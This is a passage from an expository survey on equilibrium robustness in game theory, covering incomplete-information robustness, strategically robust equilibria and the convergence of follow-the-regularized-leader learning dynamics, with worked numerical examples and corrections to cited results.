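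Kajii and Morris construct an elaboration in which player 3 is certain to show heads in two rare states. Player 1, who cannot tell these from a third state, expects heads with probability at least 2/3. Tails therefore gives player 1 an expected payoff of at least 1/3, which is more than the safe action gives. Player 2 in turn expects tails from player 1 and shows heads. The reasoning continues from player to player in a cycle, and it implies that nobody plays safe in any state. The argument still works if all the payoffs change slightly.

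### What counts as a small doubt

As with payoff errors, whether an equilibrium is robust depends on which games count as close. Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium survives if the players' information is independent, or if the number of states has a fixed limit as ε shrinks. They do not find the second restriction very reassuring. They argue that with a limit of M states, one should still allow an ε of about 1/M, and the negative results then hold again.

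*Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 2020) compares several restrictions in a setting where a player either has ordinary payoffs or is committed to one action. If it is very likely that ordinary payoffs are common p-belief for p close to 1, all strict equilibria survive. If the players' types are independent, the equilibria that survive are exactly those that are KM-stable on their own. In that case, the possibility of a committed opponent has the same effect as a tremble.

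Takahashi and Tercieux (2020), in *Robust Equilibrium Outcomes in Sequential Games under Almost Common Certainty of Payoffs*, also find a close link between robustness and Kohlberg-Mertens (KM) stability in games played in stages. They require the original payoffs to remain almost common knowledge. A typical game then has at least one robust outcome, but it may have no robust equilibrium. Hyperstable components are always robust in this sense, and every robust outcome is KM-stable.

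In the outside-option game, one of their examples, the equilibrium in which player 1 stays out is not robust. Suppose a rare type of player 1 always plays L. If the ordinary types stay out, player 2 replies to entry with l, and the ordinary types then prefer to enter. In the entry game, the equilibrium with the empty threat survives small errors in the final payoffs, but a rare type of entrant that always enters eliminates it, as occasional slips do.

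Almost nothing is robust under a looser notion of closeness between beliefs. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated deletion of actions that are not a best reply to any belief about the other players' remaining actions. All four actions in the coordination game are rationalizable. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) shows that an arbitrarily small change in a player's beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. Here, two players have similar beliefs if they agree closely about the payoffs, about what others believe about the payoffs, and so on up to some high level, even if they disagree completely beyond it.

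Under this notion, even (T,L) can fail to be robust. Let state k have probability 0.8 × 0.2ᵏ, and let player 2 always play R in state 0. If player 1 learns that the state is 0 or 1, player 1 gives state 0 probability 0.83, which is above 3/4, and so plays B. Repeating this reasoning along the chain leaves B and R as the only choices in every state. This includes state 20, where both players know that payoffs are ordinary, know that both know this, and so on for 19 levels.

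Weinstein and Yildiz would count the beliefs in state 20 as close to common knowledge of the coordination game. For Kajii and Morris, the elaboration is far from that game because player 2 has unusual payoffs 80 percent of the time. By their bound, if unusual payoffs have a probability below 2/3, some equilibrium still has (T,L) in at least one state.

Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem implies that a refinement's prediction is robust in their sense only if it holds for every rationalizable action, in which case the refinement was unnecessary. They defend their notion for situations with no actual initial stage at which the players share probabilities, so that the states and their probabilities serve only to describe the players' current beliefs. An analyst who knows how often players have unusual payoffs has better reason to use Kajii and Morris's notion.

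The theorem also assumes that every action is dominant under some payoffs the players can conceive of. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* argues that this is often unnecessarily demanding, because it drops all common knowledge about payoffs. For example, if everyone knows that no player could have payoffs that make B or R dominant, the chain against (T,L) has no state 0 to start from.

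### Later results on robustness to incomplete information

The condition on the sum of the probabilities is harder to meet with more players. Suppose ten players each choose T or B, and everyone gets 3 if all choose T, 1 if all choose B and 0 otherwise. For the equilibrium in which all choose T, each player still needs to assign a probability of only 1/4 to the others all choosing T, but these probabilities sum to 2.5.

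*Strict robustness to incomplete information* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2023) describes how later work used potentials to cover such cases. The common payoff in this game is a potential, and it is highest when all choose T. The game is also supermodular, meaning that a player's gain from choosing T over B never falls when others switch to T. In supermodular potential games, a unique maximiser of the potential is robust, so the equilibrium in which all choose T is robust.

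Morris and colleagues also combine rare large errors with frequent small ones. An equilibrium is strictly robust if it survives when, with probability 1 − ε, players only expect their payoffs to be within η of the original ones. Every strictly robust equilibrium is essential. In Nash's fourth example, where players cannot affect their own payoffs, every profile is robust to incomplete information but none is strictly robust. (T,L) and the equilibrium of matching pennies are strictly robust, while (B,R) is strategically robust but not strictly robust, so neither property implies the other. For supermodular games with two actions per player, Morris and colleagues identify exactly which equilibria are strictly robust, using a weaker kind of potential that tracks only best replies.

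In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2025) start from a game with incomplete information and ask whether its predictions survive further uncertainty. Their solution concept lets players correlate their actions through signals that reveal nothing new about the payoffs or about one another's information. They give a sufficient condition for robustness based on a generalised potential. In supermodular potential games, the robust solution is an ordinary equilibrium that doesn't use such signals, but in other games it need not be.

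### Three notions with similar names

The "strategically robust equilibrium" of *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* perturbs the opponents' play. Each player chooses a strategy that maximises

the minimum of uᵢ(xᵢ; σ) over all σ within distance ε of x₋ᵢ,

where x₋ᵢ is the opponents' equilibrium play. The distance is the cost of turning one probability distribution into the other by moving probability between actions. Such an equilibrium exists for every ε if the action sets are finite, or if they are compact and the payoffs continuous. At ε = 0 it is a Nash equilibrium, and for very large ε each player simply maximises their worst possible payoff.

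In between, it need not be a Nash equilibrium. In one example, a driver approaches a family waiting to cross the road. The driver would do best to maintain speed if the family were certain to wait, but at a suitable ε the driver slows down in case they step out.

*Robustness to strategic uncertainty* (Andersson, Argenton and Weibull, 2014) perturbs players' beliefs about one another's actions, in games where an action is a number. In the earlier version (Andersson, Argenton and Weibull, 2010), each player treats an opponent's action sⱼ as sⱼ + t·e, where e is random noise with a smooth distribution. A profile is robust if, for some choice of noise distributions, it is the limit of equilibria of the perturbed games as t shrinks to zero. It is strictly robust if this holds for every allowed choice.

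Since equilibria can move with t, the producers' equilibrium at (3, 3) passes, although it is not strategically robust. The definition is more selective in some games. When firms with rising marginal costs compete on price, many prices can be equilibria, but only one passes. At that price, a firm that served the whole market would earn zero profit. Andersson and colleagues point out that laboratory experiments with more than two firms mostly found this price.

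*State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games* (Sun and Guo, 2026) defines state-robust equilibrium for large populations, where payoffs depend on the share of people using each strategy. The definition perturbs the shares used to calculate payoffs and keeps the payoff functions fixed. A profile x is state-robust if each population's part of x remains a best reply at every nearby set of shares in which every strategy has some users.

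In typical games with payoffs linear in the shares, the state-robust equilibria are exactly the strict pure ones, and so are the strategically robust equilibria. The two sets can differ when there are ties. If we treat the game with Out and In as one between two populations, (Out, L) is state-robust for the same reason that it is KM-stable, but it is not strategically robust.

The definitions give different results for the coordination game. In the transport distance, each unit of probability moved from one action to the other counts as 1. In Andersson and colleagues' definition, the row player's action is the probability of playing T, and the column player's is the probability of playing L.

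| Notion | What varies | (T,L) | (B,R) | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strategic robustness | payoffs | passes | passes | fails |
| robustness to incomplete information | what players know about payoffs | passes | fails | fails |
| strategically robust equilibrium, transport version | opponents' play, up to ε | for ε up to 3/4 | for ε up to 1/4 | for every ε |
| robustness to strategic uncertainty | beliefs about opponents' actions | passes | passes | passes |
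| state-robust equilibrium | population shares | passes | passes | fails |

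## Which equilibria learning algorithms reach

The tests so far start with the players at an equilibrium and check whether some change would dislodge them. In many applications, the players start elsewhere and adjust their actions each round using noisy information about their payoffs. Lotidis and colleagues prove that, for a large family of learning algorithms, such players converge to a strategically robust equilibrium if they start close enough to it. For other equilibria, convergence can depend on the algorithm or fail altogether.

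### Follow the regularized leader

The family is called "follow the regularized leader", or FTRL. Each player keeps a score yᵢ, which is a running total of estimated payoff gradients, and chooses the action that does best against that total minus a penalty:

yᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = yᵢ,ₜ + γv̂ᵢ,ₜ

xᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = the action x in Xᵢ that maximises ⟨yᵢ,ₜ₊₁, x⟩ − hᵢ(x).

Here v̂ᵢ,ₜ is the player's estimate of the gradient at the current actions, and γ is a positive step size. The penalty hᵢ, called the regularizer, is a strongly convex function. Without it, a player would jump from one extreme action to another whenever the totals changed sign.

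The Euclidean regularizer, h(x) = ‖x‖²/2, makes the player choose the permitted action closest to the score. A firm with a capacity of 2 units produces 1.4 if its score is 1.4, and 2 if its score is 7. The entropic regularizer, the sum of x·log x over the probabilities in a player's mixed strategy, makes the probability of each pure strategy proportional to the exponential of its score. If T's score leads B's by 2 in the coordination game, player 1 plays T with probability 0.88. Regularizers like this one, which always give every strategy positive probability, are called steep. The Euclidean regularizer gives probability zero to a strategy whose score falls far enough behind.

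FTRL is popular because it guarantees low regret, meaning that in the long run no fixed action would have earned a player noticeably more on average. But low regret does little to determine where play goes. Boone and Mertikopoulos give an example in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*. Two players each have strategies A, B, C and D, where B's payoff is always 1/3 lower than A's, and D's is always 1/3 lower than C's. If they play (B,B) half the time and (D,D) the other half, each earns 2/3 on average, while a player who had always chosen A would have earned 1/2. Neither player has any regret, even though both play only dominated strategies.

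### Two kinds of feedback

Lotidis and colleagues consider two ways for players to estimate their gradients. In the first, each player observes the true gradient plus noise that averages zero and rarely takes extreme values.

In the second, players see only their own payoffs. To estimate the slope of their payoff, each player tries an action a short distance δ from the intended one, in a random direction, and multiplies the resulting payoff by that direction and by the number of dimensions divided by δ. Suppose a player's payoff equals their action x, the intended action is 0.5, and δ = 0.1. The player tries 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, so the estimate is either 0.6/0.1 = 6 or −0.4/0.1 = −4. The average is 1, the correct slope, but each estimate is far off. A smaller δ reduces the bias for curved payoffs but increases the noise, so in the theorem δ shrinks in proportion to 1/tᵖ, with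 p between 0 and 1/2.

### Why play settles at a robust equilibrium

Let x\* be a strategically robust equilibrium and d any positive probability, such as 0.01. If the constant step size γ is small enough and play starts close enough to x\*, play converges to x\* with probability at least 1 − d. This holds for both kinds of feedback and every regularizer in the family, even if payoffs are not concave. Mertikopoulos and Zhou had proved a similar result for sharp equilibria of concave games, but with steps that shrink over time to suppress the noise.

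The proof starts from the geometric test, by which every feasible direction at x\* lowers payoffs at a positive rate. Since gradients vary continuously, the same is true a little way off. One can therefore choose finitely many directions z₁, ..., zᵣ that generate all the feasible ones, and a number c > 0, such that ⟨v(x), zⱼ⟩ ≤ −c for every x near x\*. As long as play stays near x\*, the scores satisfy

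⟨yₜ₊₁, zⱼ⟩ ≤ ⟨y₁, zⱼ⟩ − cγt + γ·(sum of the noise along zⱼ).

The second term falls in proportion to t, while the sum of the noise terms grows only about as fast as √t because they average zero. The left side therefore goes to minus infinity for every j, which means the scores move ever deeper into the polar cone. Any action away from x\* then has a large negative product with the score, which the bounded regularizer cannot offset, so the chosen action approaches x\*.

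The inequality fails if early noise pushes play out of the region near x\*. The noise can outweigh the drift only for a limited number of rounds, and its effect on the scores in that time is proportional to the step size γ. A small γ therefore makes an escape unlikely.

In the producers' game with capacities of 2, both gradients are at least 3 at every permitted pair of outputs, so the starting point doesn't matter. With the Euclidean regularizer, γ = 0.1 and no noise, firms that start at zero reach (2, 2) in four steps. Their scores then keep rising by 0.3 a step, reaching about 17 after another 50 steps, and any score above 2 gives an output of 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would have moved each score by only about 0.7 over those 50 steps.

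In other games the starting point determines the outcome. Suppose both players of the coordination game begin with the same probability p of playing T and L, and observe their gradients exactly. Each player's first strategy earns 4p − 1 more than the second, so play goes to (T,L) if p is above 1/4 and to (B,R) if it is below. Both equilibria are strategically robust, so robustness doesn't determine which one the players reach.

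### Scores and projected gradient steps

Projected gradient ascent is closely related to FTRL, but it adds each new gradient to the current action rather than to a running score, and then moves to the nearest permitted action. It therefore keeps no record of how far past the boundary earlier gradients would have carried the player.

Lotidis and colleagues compare the two methods on the problem of maximising x on [0, 1], with noise that adds 1 to the slope or subtracts 1 with equal probability. They state that under projected gradient ascent, a player at x = 1 drops to 1 − γ half the time. This is a slip, because the true slope is 1, so the noisy slope is either 0 or 2 and never lowers x.

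Their conclusion does hold with noise of plus or minus 2, which makes the observed slope −1 or 3. With γ = 0.1, a player at 1 drops to 0.9 half the time. In the long run the player is at 1 in only about 46 percent of rounds, and the average action is about 0.88. Under FTRL with the Euclidean regularizer, the score rises by 0.1 a step on average. Starting from 0, it is about 10 after 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 2. The player chooses 1 whenever the score is at least 1, so eventually the player stays at 1 for good.

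Strategic robustness alone doesn't guarantee convergence under every sensible gradient method. But for steep regularizers, the corresponding version of projected gradient ascent coincides with FTRL.

### How fast play converges

Lotidis and colleagues calculate how fast play converges to a robust equilibrium when the action sets are polyhedral and the regularizer is a sum of one term per coordinate. With the entropic regularizer, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks geometrically.

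In a finite game, the rate of convergence depends on the losses from deviating. Near (B,R) in the coordination game, T earns about 1 less than B, so each step multiplies the probability of T by about e^(−γ). With γ = 0.1, that probability falls by about 10 percent per step. Near (T,L), the loss is about 3, so the probability of B falls by about 26 percent per step. Since the tolerance is half the smallest loss, nearby play converges faster to the equilibrium that withstands larger payoff errors.

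The same calculation applies to errors in the analyst's model. If each modeled payoff is within 0.3 of its true value, a player who deviates from (B,R) loses at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in the true game. Players who learn from the true payoffs and start close enough still converge to (B,R), and in the long run the probability of a deviation falls by at least 4 percent per step.

Under the Euclidean regularizer, play that converges reaches the equilibrium after finitely many steps. With a penalty of −4√x per coordinate, the distance to equilibrium shrinks only like 1/t². Convergence is slower still when the step sizes shrink. With γₜ = 0.1/t, the first 1,000 step sizes sum to about 0.75, which only roughly halves the probability of T near (B,R), whereas constant step sizes of 0.1 sum to 100.

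With payoff-only feedback, these rates apply to the intended action xₜ. The action a player takes also includes the trial step δ, which shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. The actions played therefore approach the equilibrium at a much slower rate than the theorem gives for xₜ.

### Equilibria in the interior

Suppose the gradients contain noise in every direction, independent and identically distributed across rounds. Then play under FTRL with a constant step size γ converges to an interior equilibrium with probability zero. If play did converge, the part of the scores that determines the players' choices would also converge, so its change from one round to the next would go to zero. But each change includes new noise multiplied by γ, so the changes cannot go to zero.

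This theorem rules out exact convergence but leaves open how far from equilibrium play ends up. In the producers' game with capacities of 5, outputs hover around (3, 3). With the Euclidean regularizer and independent noise with standard deviation 1 in each gradient, each firm's output keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.19 when γ = 0.1 and about 0.06 when γ = 0.01. The equilibrium is still a good forecast of average output.

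In the coordination game, play moves away from the mixed equilibrium to (T,L), even without noise, if both probabilities start at 0.26 instead of 0.25. In matching pennies with exact feedback and the entropic regularizer, play circles the even mixture and drifts slowly outward. According to *Refined best reply correspondence and dynamics* (Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics, 2013), Hofbauer and Swinkels and later Hart and Mas-Colell showed that this instability is not specific to FTRL. They found that, in a class of games that each have a single, mixed equilibrium, any reasonable deterministic process in continuous time fails to make that equilibrium stable and attracting in at least one game.

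Lotidis and colleagues prove that any point to which FTRL converges without noise is an equilibrium. Their proof shows that no player could gain by following the gradient there, which makes the point an equilibrium if payoffs are concave. Without concavity, play can get stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium. For example, a player who earns x² and starts at 0 stays there because the gradient is zero, even though any other x would earn more.

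### A corner that only some regularizers reach

Robustness also fails at a corner where the payoff has zero slope, such as the optimum x = 0 of −(3/4)x^(4/3) on [0, 1]. Lotidis and colleagues run FTRL on this problem with normally distributed noise of variance 1 and a constant γ below 1. From every starting point, play converges to 0 with probability 0 when the regularizer is h(x) = x·log x, and with probability 1 when it is h(x) = −2√x.

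For x to reach 0, the score must go to minus infinity. The slope of the payoff lowers the score, but more slowly as x approaches 0. The outcome therefore depends on how small x already is at a given score. The table shows the case of a score of −30 with γ = 0.1.

| Regularizer | Action x | Average fall in the score per step |
|---|---|---|
| x·log x | 0.00000000000003 | 0.000003 |
| −2√x | 0.0011 | 0.0104 |

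Lamperti (1960) proved that a random walk at distance z from its starting region, with steps of variance s², keeps returning if its outward drift is below s²/(2z) and escapes for good if the drift exceeds this threshold by a fixed factor. Here the threshold is 0.01/60, or about 0.00017. Under the entropic regularizer, the drift soon falls below the threshold, so the score keeps returning, and each return moves x away from 0. Under the regularizer −2√x, the drift stays above the threshold.

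Although excursions away from 0 never stop, and play therefore converges with probability zero, the player is very likely to be close to 0 in a late round. The score has almost no drift when it is very negative and is pushed back firmly when it is high, so the share of time it spends in any fixed range tends to zero.

Lotidis and colleagues conclude that robustness is "essentially necessary" for dependable convergence. Their example proves that without the robustness assumption, the convergence theorem doesn't hold for every regularizer. Learning can still reach a non-robust equilibrium, as it does in the example with one of the two regularizers. The example also doesn't show that every non-robust equilibrium has some regularizer under which learning fails to reach it.

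A short argument fills that gap for one player choosing from an interval. Under the Euclidean regularizer, the player chooses 0 whenever the score is zero or less. If the slope at 0 is zero, only noise moves the score while the player is there, so the score rises above zero infinitely often and the player leaves 0. Every endpoint with zero slope therefore fails under at least one regularizer. Some fail under all three regularizers considered here. With the payoff −x²/2, for example, the push on the score under the regularizer −2√x is proportional to 1/z², which is too weak to keep the score from returning.

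Boone and Mertikopoulos show that, in finite games, a pure profile is stable and attracting under regularized learning exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. Balkenborg and Schlag, in *On the Evolutionary Selection of Nash Equilibrium Components*, describe the same equivalence as well known for common evolutionary dynamics, in which populations of players gradually shift toward strategies that earn more.

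### Sets closed under better replies

Play that doesn't settle at a single profile may still settle in a set of profiles. One kind of set contains all profiles in which each player mixes only among certain chosen pure strategies. Such a set is closed under better replies if, at each of its profiles, every pure strategy that would earn a player at least as much as the current one is also among that player's chosen strategies. In the coordination game, (T,L) alone is such a closed set, and so is (B,R). In matching pennies, some player gains by switching at every pure profile, so the only such closed set is the set of all profiles.

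Boone and Mertikopoulos prove that for steep regularizers, a set of this form is stable and attracting under regularized learning if and only if it is closed under better replies. "Stable and attracting" means that play that starts near the set stays near it and converges to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem allows constant step sizes and payoff-only feedback, as long as the bias of the estimates goes to zero and their noise grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds. Every finite game has a minimal set closed under better replies, and if such a set is a single profile, that profile is a strict equilibrium.

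The result extends one by Ritzberger and Weibull (1995, *Evolutionary Selection in Normal–Form Games*) for deterministic dynamics in continuous time. These include the replicator dynamics, in which the share of players using a strategy grows in proportion to how much better than average that strategy does.

A set can be closed under better replies even when ties keep the equilibria in it from being strict. In the coordination game with a copy T′ of T, neither (T,L) nor (T′,L) is strict, but the set of profiles in which player 1 mixes T and T′ in any proportion and player 2 plays L is closed under better replies. Learners who start near this set converge to it, and both players get a payoff of 3 at every profile in it.

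### Implication or equivalence?

Kohlberg and Mertens distinguished strategic stability from dynamic stability, the stability of a process by which players adjust. In their introduction, Lotidis and colleagues summarise Ritzberger and Weibull's result as an equivalence between the two, in which a set of mixtures over given pure strategies is strategically stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense if and only if it is stable and attracting under the replicator dynamics.

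The original result is weaker. Ritzberger and Weibull show that every set of this form that is stable and attracting under their dynamics contains a component of equilibria that withstands small payoff changes, and hence a KM-stable set. The equivalence is between dynamic stability and closedness under better replies. The argument does not show that containing a KM-stable set implies either property, and Boone and Mertikopoulos also describe the implication as one-way.

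The game in which player 1 chooses Out or In shows that the converse is false. The set {(Out, L)} is KM-stable and, as a single pure profile, has the required form. But R earns player 2 as much as L against Out, so the set is not closed under better replies. Suppose player 1 starts with probability 0.01 of playing In, and player 2 with probability 0.9 of playing L. Under the replicator dynamics, In dies out so quickly that the probability of L rises only to about 0.901. Play is attracted instead to the larger set in which player 1 plays Out and player 2 plays any strategy.

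Learning can even converge to an equilibrium that belongs to no KM-stable set. In the entry game, suppose the entrant initially enters with probability 0.01 and the incumbent plans to fight with probability 0.9. With exact feedback and the entropic regularizer, entry dies out before the incumbent has much reason to change its plan. The empty threat therefore survives, and the probability of planning to fight settles at about 0.898. But the equilibria in which the entrant stays out do not form an attracting set, because entering is better than staying out once the incumbent is likely enough to accommodate. Persistent noise in the incumbent's estimates can make accommodation that likely.

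Other papers also derive strategic stability from dynamics. *Evolution and Strategic Stability* (Swinkels 1992) gives a condition, natural in evolutionary models, under which a set of profiles must have a strategically stable subset. *From evolutionary to strategic stability* (Demichelis and Ritzberger) uses the index. If some dynamics in a broad class makes a component stable and attracting, the component's index must equal its Euler characteristic, a number that describes its shape (1 for a single point or a convex set, 0 for a closed loop). If that number is not zero, the component contains a strategically stable set.

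The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game fails this condition because its index is −1 and its Euler characteristic is 1. None of these dynamics can therefore make it stable and attracting, although it is both KM-stable and hyperstable. The equilibria with Out in van Damme's game also fail, although they contain KM-stable sets. They form a convex set, which has Euler characteristic 1, but their index is 0. The closed loop of equilibria in Kohlberg and Mertens's game fails too. It is the game's only component of equilibria, so its index is +1, but its Euler characteristic is 0.

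### When the sets are too large

Sets closed under better replies can be so large that they predict almost nothing. Balkenborg and colleagues add a strategy C to a version of matching pennies. Here is their game with its parameter set to 0.1:

| | H | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| **T** | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| **C** | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 |

An even mixture of H and T always earns player 2 more than C, so C is strictly dominated. But at (H,H) player 2 earns 0 and would earn 0.1 by switching to C, so C is a better reply there. The only set closed under better replies is the whole game, which includes C. This is a counterexample to Boone and Mertikopoulos, who list the absence of dominated strategies among the properties of minimal sets closed under better replies.

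Under FTRL with the entropic regularizer and unbiased feedback, the probability of C nevertheless goes to zero from any starting point. This happens because the average of the scores of H and T rises by at least 0.1γ more per round than the score of C, apart from noise that averages out. The set without C fails the test only because play that starts very near it can move away for a while. If player 2 starts with almost all probability on H, a little on C and far less on T, C can get most of the probability before T overtakes it.

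Balkenborg and colleagues argue that gradual imitation of this kind is less plausible for well-informed players, who would switch straight to a best reply. Under these best-reply dynamics, players never adopt C, and the smallest attracting set contains only H and T. What an analyst can rule out therefore depends on how the players learn, even when the analyst knows every payoff.
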